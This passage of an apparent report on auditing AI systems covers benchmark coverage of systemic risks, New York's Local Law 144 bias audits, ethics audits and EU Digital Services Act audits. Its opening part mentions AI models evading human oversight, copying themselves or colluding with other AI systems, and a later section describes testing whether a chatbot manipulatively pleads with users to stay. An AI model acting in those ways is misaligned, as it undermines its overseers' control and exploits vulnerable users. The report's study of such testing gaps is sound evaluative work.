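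No questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research automatically, three capabilities that matter for loss of control. None tested its propensity to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. There were 5 questions on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 on cyberattacks. More than 100,000 questions counted as tests of hallucination, the tendency to state false information as fact.

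Prandi and colleagues also grouped the capabilities and propensities under the Code's four systemic risks. The results show what happens when a study counts loosely related questions:

- Harmful manipulation has 88.2% coverage, or 171,846 questions. Only 642 of them, about 0.3% of the whole collection, address a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the rest are questions on hallucination and bias, including tens of thousands of exam questions that count because a wrong answer is a false statement.
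- Loss of control has 0.4%, or 844 questions. Of these, 813 concern misalignment with human values, and most of those test whether the model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams.

A model could answer nearly all of those questions correctly and still be very good at deceiving people, yet a developer could cite the 88.2% as evidence that public tests cover manipulation well. Prandi and colleagues warn that large totals like this can create a false sense of security.

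The zeros are more robust than the large totals, but they also have limits. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks because they considered them less relevant to safety, though some readers would count a test of fixing real software bugs as partial evidence about a model's ability to do AI research. The kappa values also give little evidence of how accurately the labelling model identifies questions about these three capabilities. If the whole collection contains few or no such questions, a sample of 597 probably contained none, so the experts' labels could not show whether the labelling model would recognise one.

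The larger limit is that the study covers only public benchmarks. Developers also commission private evaluations, from METR among others, which the study could not count. Prandi and colleagues knew this and aimed to describe the evidence that companies make public. They found that six public benchmarks had no questions on these capabilities in 2025, which does not show that nobody tests for them.

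No other team appears to have repeated the count, but some later evaluations cover loss of control. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a set of loss-of-control scenarios linked to the Code. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) also has loss-of-control scenarios among its evaluations, and it shows users where data are missing and how a different way of combining scores would change the total. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the evidence on the relevant capabilities and propensities as "scattered and unevenly evaluated". An auditor who repeated the count today would find some tests and would then have to judge their quality.

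A yes or no is therefore less useful for this step than a record of whether a test exists, whether it is public, and which part of the risk it covers. Galdon Clavell and colleagues do something similar in their entry on data leaks, which shows an empty slot for each route without a test, currently two of the four.

### Missing risks and unequal risks

A framework loses no marks for omitting a risk that is missing from the list used to score it. Neither the Eticas taxonomy nor the 24 MIT subdomains have a separate heading for copyright, although one MIT subdomain mentions the loss of confidential intellectual property. A framework that ignored the copyright dispute over training data could therefore get full marks on the MIT list. Scoring a framework against two lists by different organisations reveals some of these omissions, but not risks missing from both.

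Most coverage figures also count every risk equally. On the MIT list, "AI welfare and rights" counts as much as "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". Suppose one framework covers only cyberattacks and fraud, and another only environmental harm and the devaluation of human effort. Each covers 2 of 24 subdomains, or 8%. If cyberattacks and fraud had a weight of 5 each, the other two risks had a weight of 2 each, and all 24 weights added up to 80, the frameworks would score 12.5% and 5%.

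The experts in the Delphi study rated the severity and likelihood of each risk, and those ratings can be used as weights. But an illustrator who has lost work to image generators might not accept them, and experts can give many risks the same rating. When finance gets the maximum vulnerability rating on 17 of 24 risks, a bank's auditor can't use those ratings to decide which of the 17 to examine first. Publishing the unweighted scores for every risk lets readers apply their own weights.

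The weights should also depend on the system. A city that buys résumé software has good reason to give a high weight to discrimination, privacy and unequal performance across groups, and no weight to weapons. For the city, a framework with detailed criteria on six subdomains can be better than one that mentions eighteen.

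## Auditing for discrimination

The city buying résumé software would probably put discrimination at the top of its list, and auditors are better equipped to measure it than any other ethical problem. They have a formula and a rule of thumb for reading the result, and New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers commission the calculation and publish it. New York has enforced the law since July 2023, and researchers and state officials have since checked how it works in practice.

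### What Local Law 144 requires

The law's yearly bias audit covers any "automated employment decision tool" that an employer uses to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city. The tool must produce a simplified output, such as a score or a ranking, and must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the software's score at 60% and an interview at 40% therefore needs an audit, but one that reverses those weights does not. Software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply is also exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

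The auditor must never have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors. The employer is responsible for having the audit done, although a vendor may commission one and share it with customers.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. The data should come from real use of the tool, and several employers may pool their records. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data instead. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate.

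The employer then posts a summary on its website with the audit date, the data source, and each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio. It must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines for violations range from $500 to $1,500 a day.

The law sets no pass mark for the audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers need not do anything specific after a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

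### Working out the ratio

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, 100 from each of four groups.

| Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men of group A | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 100 women of group A | 38 | 38% | 0.76 |
| 100 men of group B | 38 | 38% | 0.76 |
| 100 women of group B | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |

The employer selected 88 of 200 men, 88 of 200 women, and 88 of 200 people from each of groups A and B, so the ratios by sex and by group are both 1.0. Only combining sex and group reveals that the employer selected women of group A and men of group B at 0.76 times the rate of the others (38 ÷ 50). US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate and does not settle whether an employer broke the law.

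Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did so, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men and 6 are women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.43. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores, because employers set their own cut-offs.

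### How samples and groupings change the result

The 0.76 in the table is weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks. If a tool gave every applicant the same 44% chance, the lowest ratio among four groups of 100 would still fall below 0.8 about half the time. With four groups of 1,000, this would almost never happen. Small samples produce low ratios partly because the formula compares each group with whichever group did best, and that group probably had some luck. In *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), one auditor says this comparison departs from the older practice of choosing the protected group before looking at the data.

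One selection can change a small group's impact ratio substantially. In the city's own worked example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The department has set no standard for statistical significance. The 2% exemption lets auditors leave out such small groups, which avoids noisy ratios but also means that nobody checks how the tool treats those groups. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024) found that published audits left out 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. If the tool has not changed, combining several years of data on a small group would be better than dropping it or trusting one year's figure.

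Pooling records from several employers makes samples larger, but it can hide discrimination. The city does not require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer 2 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
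| Pooled | 120 of 400 (30%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 1.25 |

Each employer selects women at three-quarters of the rate for men, but the pooled figures appear to favour women because most of the women applied to the employer with the higher selection rate. Both employers could publish the pooled audit, which would hide the lower selection rate for women at each of them.

Missing data adds more uncertainty. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, but does not know the sex of 30 other applicants. If all 30 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 45 ÷ 130 to 75 ÷ 130, and the ratio anywhere from 0.69 to 1.15. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where they could do the calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants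 with missing data are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

### What employers published

Between late October and early November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues, who organised the search, report that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the result may not hold for lower-paid work. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

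The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such tool, some may have decided that theirs is exempt, and others may have an audit they prefer not to show. Because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that shows no audit is breaking it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The audits that employers published look much more favourable when counted by ratio than by audit. Wright and colleagues found only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports, published up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for the combinations), so if each ratio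 independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 40% of full audits would still contain at least one. The second collection was also larger and more recent. Neither figure covers tools whose audits were not published.

Those unpublished audits may well show worse results. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. In a companion study, Wright and colleagues reported that people in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can cost an employer less than publishing it, because the fine for a single continuing violation cannot exceed $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.7 could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a more expensive case.

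The interviews also raise doubts about the data behind published audits. Auditors said that vendors resisted handing over records and that non-disclosure agreements hindered their work. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half female. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which the city forbids. Another auditor pointed out that the rules give so little guidance on which records to use that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that give "stellar results". Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but published documents support some of the concern. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data, including some for which the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which cannot show how the tool treats real people.

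In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The sample is small and the violations are only potential, but the gap suggests that the city's checks were missing most problems. The Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, adds that officials had particular trouble with null compliance, where an employer had neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted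 an audit.

Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and would gain from stricter enforcement.

### What a good ratio leaves open

Local Law 144 has no criterion for *validity*, meaning whether a tool's scores predict how well people do the job. A tool that chose applicants by tossing a coin would be useless, but its impact ratios would be close to 1.0 in any large sample. Employers need to know a tool's validity for their own purposes and for legal reasons, because they have to justify using a tool that produces a ratio below 0.8.

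The ratio also doesn't show why a disparity exists. Women may score lower because the software penalises career breaks, or because more of them applied for the most competitive jobs. To distinguish these causes, an auditor can calculate the ratio for each job, or submit pairs of résumés that differ in only one respect. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses "auditing" to mean experiments that control the factors which may influence a decision. Bertrand and Mullainathan's study using fictitious résumés was an experiment of this kind. The New York rules allow an auditor to do such work but do not require it.

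The law covers only sex and race, not age, disability, pregnancy or religion. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, settled a case about a system that automatically rejected older applicants. That system could have had perfect ratios for sex and race. An auditor could calculate the same ratio for age if employers recorded it, but disability is harder because it takes many forms, each affecting few applicants.

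People usually make the final hiring decision, which an audit of the software doesn't measure. If the software passes 40 men and 40 women to a recruiter who hires 8 of the men and 4 of the women, the audit still reports a ratio of 1.0. An audit can also show a disparity that is absent from the final hires, if recruiters notice and correct the software's mistakes. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the city's rules let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so many auditors will examine only the software.

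The hardest problem is that reasonable measures of fairness conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, and the software identifies them perfectly. It selects 50 men and 30 women, so the impact ratio is 0.6, even though in both groups it selects every qualified applicant and no one else. To bring the ratio to 1.0 while still selecting 80 people, it would have to select 40 men and 40 women, rejecting 10 qualified men and accepting 10 unqualified women.

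Better software cannot remove this conflict, because for any group:

selection rate = share of applicants who are qualified × share of qualified applicants selected ÷ share of selected applicants who are qualified

If the last two terms are the same for men and women, the impact ratio equals the ratio of the shares of each group who are qualified, here 30 ÷ 50. All three measures can be equal across the two groups only if the same share of each group is qualified.

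Much then depends on how the employer decides who is "qualified". If it uses past performance ratings from managers who underrated women, the true shares may be equal, and the 0.6 reflects the managers' bias. If the ratings are sound, a ratio of 1.0 would be unfair to the rejected men. The impact ratio avoids this question by ignoring qualifications, which is an advantage for a legal duty because employers know whom they invited but never find out how the people they rejected would have performed. However, it cannot distinguish a biased tool from an accurate one that reflects unequal opportunities earlier in life. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists uncertainty about which fairness measure suits the context among the obstacles auditors commonly face.

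### How employers and vendors reply

Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues' criticism, 23 said that the law did not cover them. They may be right, since the definition exempts any employer that gives the software's score no more weight than another factor. When the city drafted its rules, civil society groups wanted to remove the definition's "substantially assist" test, while industry wanted to keep it. Groves and colleagues found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions.

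Vendors and hiring platforms told the city the law was too broad and burdensome. One platform proposed letting internal teams do the audits, and a vendor objected that the ten-day notice would slow down hiring in New York. Vendors also say that auditors' requests could expose proprietary systems and sensitive applicant data. The concern about data is legitimate, but auditors already limit this risk through controlled access to the relevant records.

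Other employers responded by not using the tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes others doing the same. Critics of regulation can call this a drawback, while supporters can reply that the law was meant to make employers more cautious about using them. But nobody has shown that the human screening that replaced the software was any fairer.

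Some companies claim more than their audits can support. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

Auditors tend to see the law as a flawed first attempt. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly. Another credited it with getting clients to start discussing responsible AI. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm Eticas sells software for these audits, want other cities and states to pass similar laws. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), their paper, lists problems with the data, the range of groups and the metrics that those laws should fix.

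### Similar duties elsewhere

Colorado has moved away from directly regulating discrimination by AI. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. Industry critics objected to its breadth, cost and the uncertainty about how to comply (Byte Back, 2026). On 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

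Colorado's new law applies to automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about people. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that it also drops the annual impact assessments. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. A rejected applicant may therefore learn that software played a part, but the law doesn't require an auditor to check whether the software rejects some groups more often. General laws against discrimination still apply, and the records that companies must keep could help someone prove a case.

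Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, but enforcement may start later because the AI developer xAI is challenging the law in court. LawFuel reports that the state cannot enforce it until 14 days after a judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Colorado's separate rules on bias in life insurance, in force since November 2023, do not require an independent audit either. In the EU, the AI Act's requirements for hiring software apply from December 2027, and vendors will assess their own products.

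## Ethical and social harms that have no agreed test

Frameworks name many ethical harms other than discrimination, or include a checklist question about them, but give no formula for measuring them. Professional AI ethics auditors have mostly worked on the problems they know how to measure.

### What ethics auditors examine

*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) reports interviews with 34 people who carry out or coordinate AI ethics audits at 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations, including consultancies, law firms and software start-ups, audited other companies. The other five, in finance, insurance, telecoms and retail, audited their own systems.

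The audits went through the same stages as a financial audit but focused narrowly on bias, privacy and explainability (whether people can understand why a system gave a particular output). The most common tests were for unequal selection, the kind New York requires. Auditors put most of their effort into identifying risks, less into measuring them and least into reducing them.

Auditors negotiated the scope of audits with clients, who had a large say and mostly wanted to prepare for regulation. Of 324 remarks about why companies commission audits, 104 mentioned regulation and 69 mentioned reputation. Many clients lacked basic records of which data their models used or who had chosen them, so auditors spent much of their time persuading companies to keep such records.

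People affected by the systems rarely took part in the audits. Auditors talked mainly to data scientists, engineers, and risk and compliance staff, and only a few interviewed members of the public. The auditors' reports went almost entirely to readers inside the client company. Many auditors also had no measure of whether an audit had succeeded, and some said they had never thought about the question.

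Schiff and colleagues did their interviews between April and August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and nearly all the work they heard about was for private companies. Practice may have broadened since. But *AI auditing* found the same concentration on bias and fairness in academic audit research, which has no clients, so commercial pressure is probably not the whole explanation. Researchers and consultants both tend to choose problems that already have data and a metric.

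### Dependence and manipulation

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine emotional dependence on chatbots, along with psychosis that AI brings on or worsens. An auditor could check a company's usage logs to see how many people talk to a chatbot for more than four hours a day, and its product documents to see whether managers have targets for time spent. Testers could also play a lonely user who says goodbye 200 times, and count how often the chatbot pleads with them to stay. A framework could then set a criterion such as "the chatbot discourages the user from leaving in no more than 1% of test conversations".

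Such a test measures what the chatbot does, but not whether anyone becomes dependent on it. If heavy users turn out to be twice as likely as light users to feel lonely, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow users for months and, ideally, limit the use of a randomly chosen group. The company could run this experiment more easily than anyone else but has little reason to publish a bad result. People also disagree about how much reliance is too much, and a daily conversation that worries one user's family may comfort someone who cannot leave the house.

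The rules cover manipulation more firmly. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to assess it, and the AI Act bans some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. An auditor could test for commercial steering by asking a chatbot the same 500 shopping questions with and without an advertiser involved, and counting how often the recommendation changes. This test is becoming more relevant. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced in summer 2026 that advertisers would be able to place ads within ChatGPT across Europe.

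Separating manipulation from persuasion is harder. A chatbot changes behaviour whether it talks a smoker into quitting or a pensioner into an unsuitable insurance policy. An auditor can look for signs of manipulation that most people would accept, such as false statements, a hidden commercial interest, or an appeal to a fear the user confided earlier. Evidence of lasting effects is much harder to get, since the logs record what the chatbot told a user but not, for example, how the user later voted.

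### Labour, copyright and energy

Some harms occur while a company is building a model, and testing the finished product cannot reveal them. For example, companies pay people to label data and rate a model's answers, and some of these workers read violent or sexual material all day. The model's outputs don't show what the workers earned. Manheim and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole development process, including data sources and the people who curate the data. They note that audits of models often leave data out.

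An auditor could check labour conditions today as factory inspectors do, by reading contracts and pay records, comparing hours with pay, and interviewing workers without their managers present. But a developer may hire a contractor who hires another contractor, and have no record except an invoice. A framework would have to give the auditor the right to trace the work through each contractor, and specify whether the standard is the local minimum wage or something higher.

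An auditor can establish which copyrighted works a developer used without ruling on whether the use was lawful, as earlier sections showed. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content. An auditor can compare the policy with the data-collection software's logs and check whether the software skipped websites whose owners had opted out. Older datasets are harder to check because nobody may have recorded where each item came from. A photograph whose owner opted out on her own site may also have entered the data through someone else's copy.

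Energy use is easier to measure than any of these harms, although hardly any of the federal documents that Hung and colleagues scored treat environmental harm in detail. An auditor can read electricity meters and bills. The AI Act also requires most developers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, which gives the auditor a figure to check. But someone has to decide which energy use to count. Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours while a company develops a model: 20 for the final training run, 30 for experiments and failed runs, and 50 for other customers. The company could accurately report 20, or 50 if it includes the experiments and failed runs. Even with a counting rule, the auditor would have no limit to compare the figure with, because setting one requires a judgment about how much the model's benefits are worth.

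### Skills, power and the case for leaving them out

The test of recruiters' skills described earlier also needs a comparison group, because recruiters might lose skill for other reasons, such as reading fewer résumés. A result from one employer would be weak evidence about a whole profession, and a lower score might not matter if nobody needs the skill any more.

Concentration of power is even harder to test for. The MIT list of risks includes it as a category, but an auditor inside one company can check only parts of it, such as who can change a model's instructions without anyone else's approval, which contracts forbid customers to use a competitor, and how long a city would need to move its services to another supplier. A city may find each of its contracts reasonable and still depend on one supplier for everything. The rest of the evidence is spread across many companies and public bodies,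 and there is no accepted measure of political influence.

Brundage and colleagues call harms like these structural risks, because they arise from the way AI changes the systems and incentives around it. Besides the loss of skills, their examples include economic transformation and a society more vulnerable to power cuts because it relies on AI. Their framework leaves these out because it covers only harms with a direct link to a company's conduct. To test their four risk categories, they reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The categories covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm.

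The exclusion has practical advantages. If ten companies sell writing assistants and students' essays get worse, an auditor examining one company cannot determine its share of the blame, and that company could not fix the problem alone. *AI auditing* found that audits with a specific scope tended to have more effect, and that those with a diffuse scope did less for accountability. An auditor who must report on both economic transformation and stolen model files may do both badly.

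However, the incident review is weaker support than it seems, because an incident database collects events and a slow loss of skill produces no event that anyone would report. The review shows only that the four categories cover the harms people notice and log. The framework's boundary is also uneven. Emotional dependence can build up as gradually as loss of skill, yet the framework includes it because one user's conversations with one product connect it to a company. That connection makes emotional dependence easier to audit, but it has no bearing on which harm is worse.

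Brundage and colleagues suggest that company-level transparency requirements could help with structural risks. An auditor could verify the figures that only a company has, such as its electricity use or the number of schools that use its chatbot. Statisticians and competition authorities could then combine the figures from all companies to study the effect on society. This would require a legal duty to report the figures, since no company has much to gain from being the only one to report.

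### The argument from contested values

Better measurement would help with many of these harms, but some critics of ethics audits have a deeper objection. The argument runs as follows:

1. An auditor compares evidence with a criterion.
2. A criterion for an ethical harm rests on a norm, a view about what people may or ought to do.
3. For many ethical harms people dispute the norm, and nothing in a company's files can settle the dispute.
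4. The auditor must therefore either adopt one side's norm or check only procedure, such as whether the company has a policy and follows it.

Auditors can judge a system against a norm they choose, but readers who reject that norm have no reason to accept the conclusion. If auditors check only procedure instead, they will pass a company that carefully follows a bad policy.

Auditors have met both problems in practice. One auditor interviewed by Schiff and colleagues had planned to define fairness, measure it and classify systems as fair or unfair, but "after I did some reading, I abandoned this idea". Others built versions of a model with different trade-offs between accuracy and bias and let the client choose among them, so the choice depended on the client's norm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by staff of a firm that sells bias audits in New York,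 acknowledges that their values and norms shaped the work.

The third step of the argument is true of some harms and false of others. Hardly anyone defends a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt herself, so an auditor who tests for this applies a norm that almost everybody already holds. People agree less about copyright. In a hypothetical case, a developer trained a model on 10 million works, of which 2 million were out of copyright, 300,000 were under licence, and 7.7 million were in copyright with no licence. The owners of 50,000 of those 7.7 million works had opted out.

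| Norm | Works used in breach of it | Share of all works |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may train on published works | 0 | 0% |
| Owners may opt out | 50,000 | 0.5% |
| Owners must agree beforehand | 7.7 million | 77% |

The auditor does not have to choose a row, because a report that gives all three lets a publisher, a developer and a court each apply the norm they accept. The argument therefore fails where rival norms depend on the same facts. It is much stronger for emotional dependence, where people disagree about which facts matter. One person would measure hours of use, another the user's own satisfaction, and a third the number of friends the user still sees. Measuring all of these would be expensive, and the auditor's choice of what to leave out would favour one side.

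Accountants faced a milder version of this problem. The rate at which a machine loses value in a company's books is partly a convention, but auditors can check the figure because a recognised body chose the rule, and nobody has to believe it is the only right one. This suggests that ethics audits need an accepted way to choose norms more than they need agreement on ethics. However, people care more about dignity and consent than about depreciation, so they will accept a convention less readily.

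### Making a company's values visible

Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, answer the objection by limiting the auditor's task to identifying and communicating the values a system already embodies, rather than writing down the correct ethics. They describe ethics-based auditing as a structured process that assesses whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms.

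For a companion chatbot, the auditor might find that the company promises to "support users' well-being" but trained the chatbot on ratings that rose with conversation length. The auditor would describe this conflict without judging how long people should talk to chatbots. A promise too vague to test becomes more useful when readers can compare it with a design decision.

The approach works only if someone outside the company learns about the conflict, but the reports that Schiff and colleagues heard about rarely went to anyone outside the client company. The audit is also easy to pass for a company that promises little. For example, a company that openly aims to maximise time spent would show no inconsistency.

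Mökander and Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it tried an ethics-based audit, and reported the results in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024). The main difficulties were applying the same standards across a decentralised organisation, deciding what the audit should cover, getting staff to change how they worked, and finding out whether the audit had made any difference. These were familiar problems for large companies, not disputes about ethics, which suggests that a company can audit itself against principles it has already adopted. The researchers asked staff which ethical requirements an audit should cover and how enforceable it should be. Patients might have given different answers, so the case is weak evidence on whether the company's principles were the right ones.

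### Users and affected people

Another response is to involve the people a system affects. They can contribute when the auditor gathers evidence and when somebody sets the criteria.

Users know things that logs omit. An auditor of the companion chatbot could ask 300 current and former users to keep a diary or share conversations of their choice. Former users are especially useful because they can describe what happened when they tried to stop. Their accounts may also reveal harms that nobody had thought to test for. But a dependent user may give the chatbot the highest possible rating, so the auditor cannot simply add up satisfaction scores.

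*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) goes further, proposing that researchers and civil society groups do their own audits alongside those that companies commission. These groups could investigate harms that no client would pay to examine. They would usually have to work from outside the company, with whatever access it or the law allows.

Participation in setting criteria addresses the contested-values argument more directly, because it changes who chooses the norm. Manheim and colleagues argue that both the people who benefit from a model and those it harms should be represented in decisions about what to audit. They add that people harmed by unjust algorithms rarely have a voice in developing standards. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji and colleagues recommend a version of this within a single company, where an ethics review board with varied members would review proposed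 projects and record its views, as boards at hospitals and universities do for research on people.

A panel on the loss of recruiters' skills might include recruiters, applicants, employers and a vendor. Recruiters could say which judgements they fear losing, and applicants could say which mistakes hurt them most. The panel might then agree on a yearly exercise in which recruiters assess unscored résumés, and on a limit to how far their accuracy may fall. An outside auditor could run the exercise without deciding how valuable human judgement is.

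The same panel would have more trouble with training data. Illustrators and developers may never agree on whether developers must get consent first, and a majority vote would not make the losing side wrong. The panel could at least set out the competing norms and the facts each one requires, as in the table above. The panel's result will also depend on who picked its members. *AI auditing* found that the balance of power between auditors, the audited company and affected people was one of the strongest influences on whether an audit had any impact. If the company chooses the panel and what it sees, the panel can end up approving a decision the company has already made.

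Participation also takes money and time. Schiff and colleagues suggest that limited resources, a lack of established methods, and worries about reputation and trade secrets may help explain why auditors seldom try it. A law could remove some of these obstacles by naming the harms itself and making companies pay for the audit. One EU law already does both.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

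The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to a binding audit of harm to society. Each year, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" they create and take steps to reduce them. These include risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' mental well-being. An outside auditor then checks whether the service complied with these duties and the Act's other requirements.

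The platform must publish the audit report. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from the research project DSA Observatory, explains that an auditor who gives anything less than a positive opinion must recommend specific measures. According to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), the platform must then correct the problem and document what it did. Fines for breaking the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

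The first 19 services published their Digital Services Act audits in late 2024. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that every audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In the second cycle, a year later, 19 of 23 services received negative opinions. These results show that auditors paid by a platform can still find against it. Services with negative opinions could still have followed most of the rules. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that, by the auditors' own assessments, companies complied with over 85% of the requirements on average in the first cycle.

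KPMG, which itself audits platforms under the Act, compared the 2024 reports and found that auditors declined to give an opinion on some obligations wherever the European Commission had an open investigation. Seven services were under investigation, and for two of them the auditor gave no overall opinion. Auditors have good reasons not to prejudge a legal case, but the Commission investigates where it suspects a breach, so readers got no independent view on some of the points where they most needed one.

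The same comparison found that auditors and platforms also interpret the duty to assess systemic risks in different ways. The Act names the harms but sets no level at which, for example, the effect on teenagers' mental health becomes unacceptable. An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote an assessment, consulted experts and took some measures, without judging whether the platform is still harming teenagers. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* lists auditors' reluctance to interpret the law and to assess systemic risk among the main weaknesses of the first cycle. This is consistent with the argument from contested values, which holds that auditors fall back on checking procedure when there is no agreed norm.

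Some of the variation has a simpler cause, which is that auditors interpreted even narrow duties differently. For example, the Act requires platforms to let users declare that a post is advertising. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audits of eight platforms popular with influencers and found that all eight passed, although the auditors had understood this duty differently and tested it with different rigour. Clearer guidance could fix that without settling any question of values.

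The auditors' background probably matters too. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes an audit culture shaped by financial auditing. X hired a different firm, then replaced it after a critical first report. Zornetta (2026) read all 19 reports for *Beyond Self-Reporting* and found significant problems in how auditors verified the data that platforms publish about themselves, even though this task should suit accountants better than judging harm to democracy.

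The risk assessments that auditors examine have not improved much either. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress on elections and public debate between the first published set and the second, from November 2025. Platforms still mostly attributed these risks to outsiders and said little about the role of their own design. An auditor who checks only whether an assessment exists would have no reason to object to these omissions.

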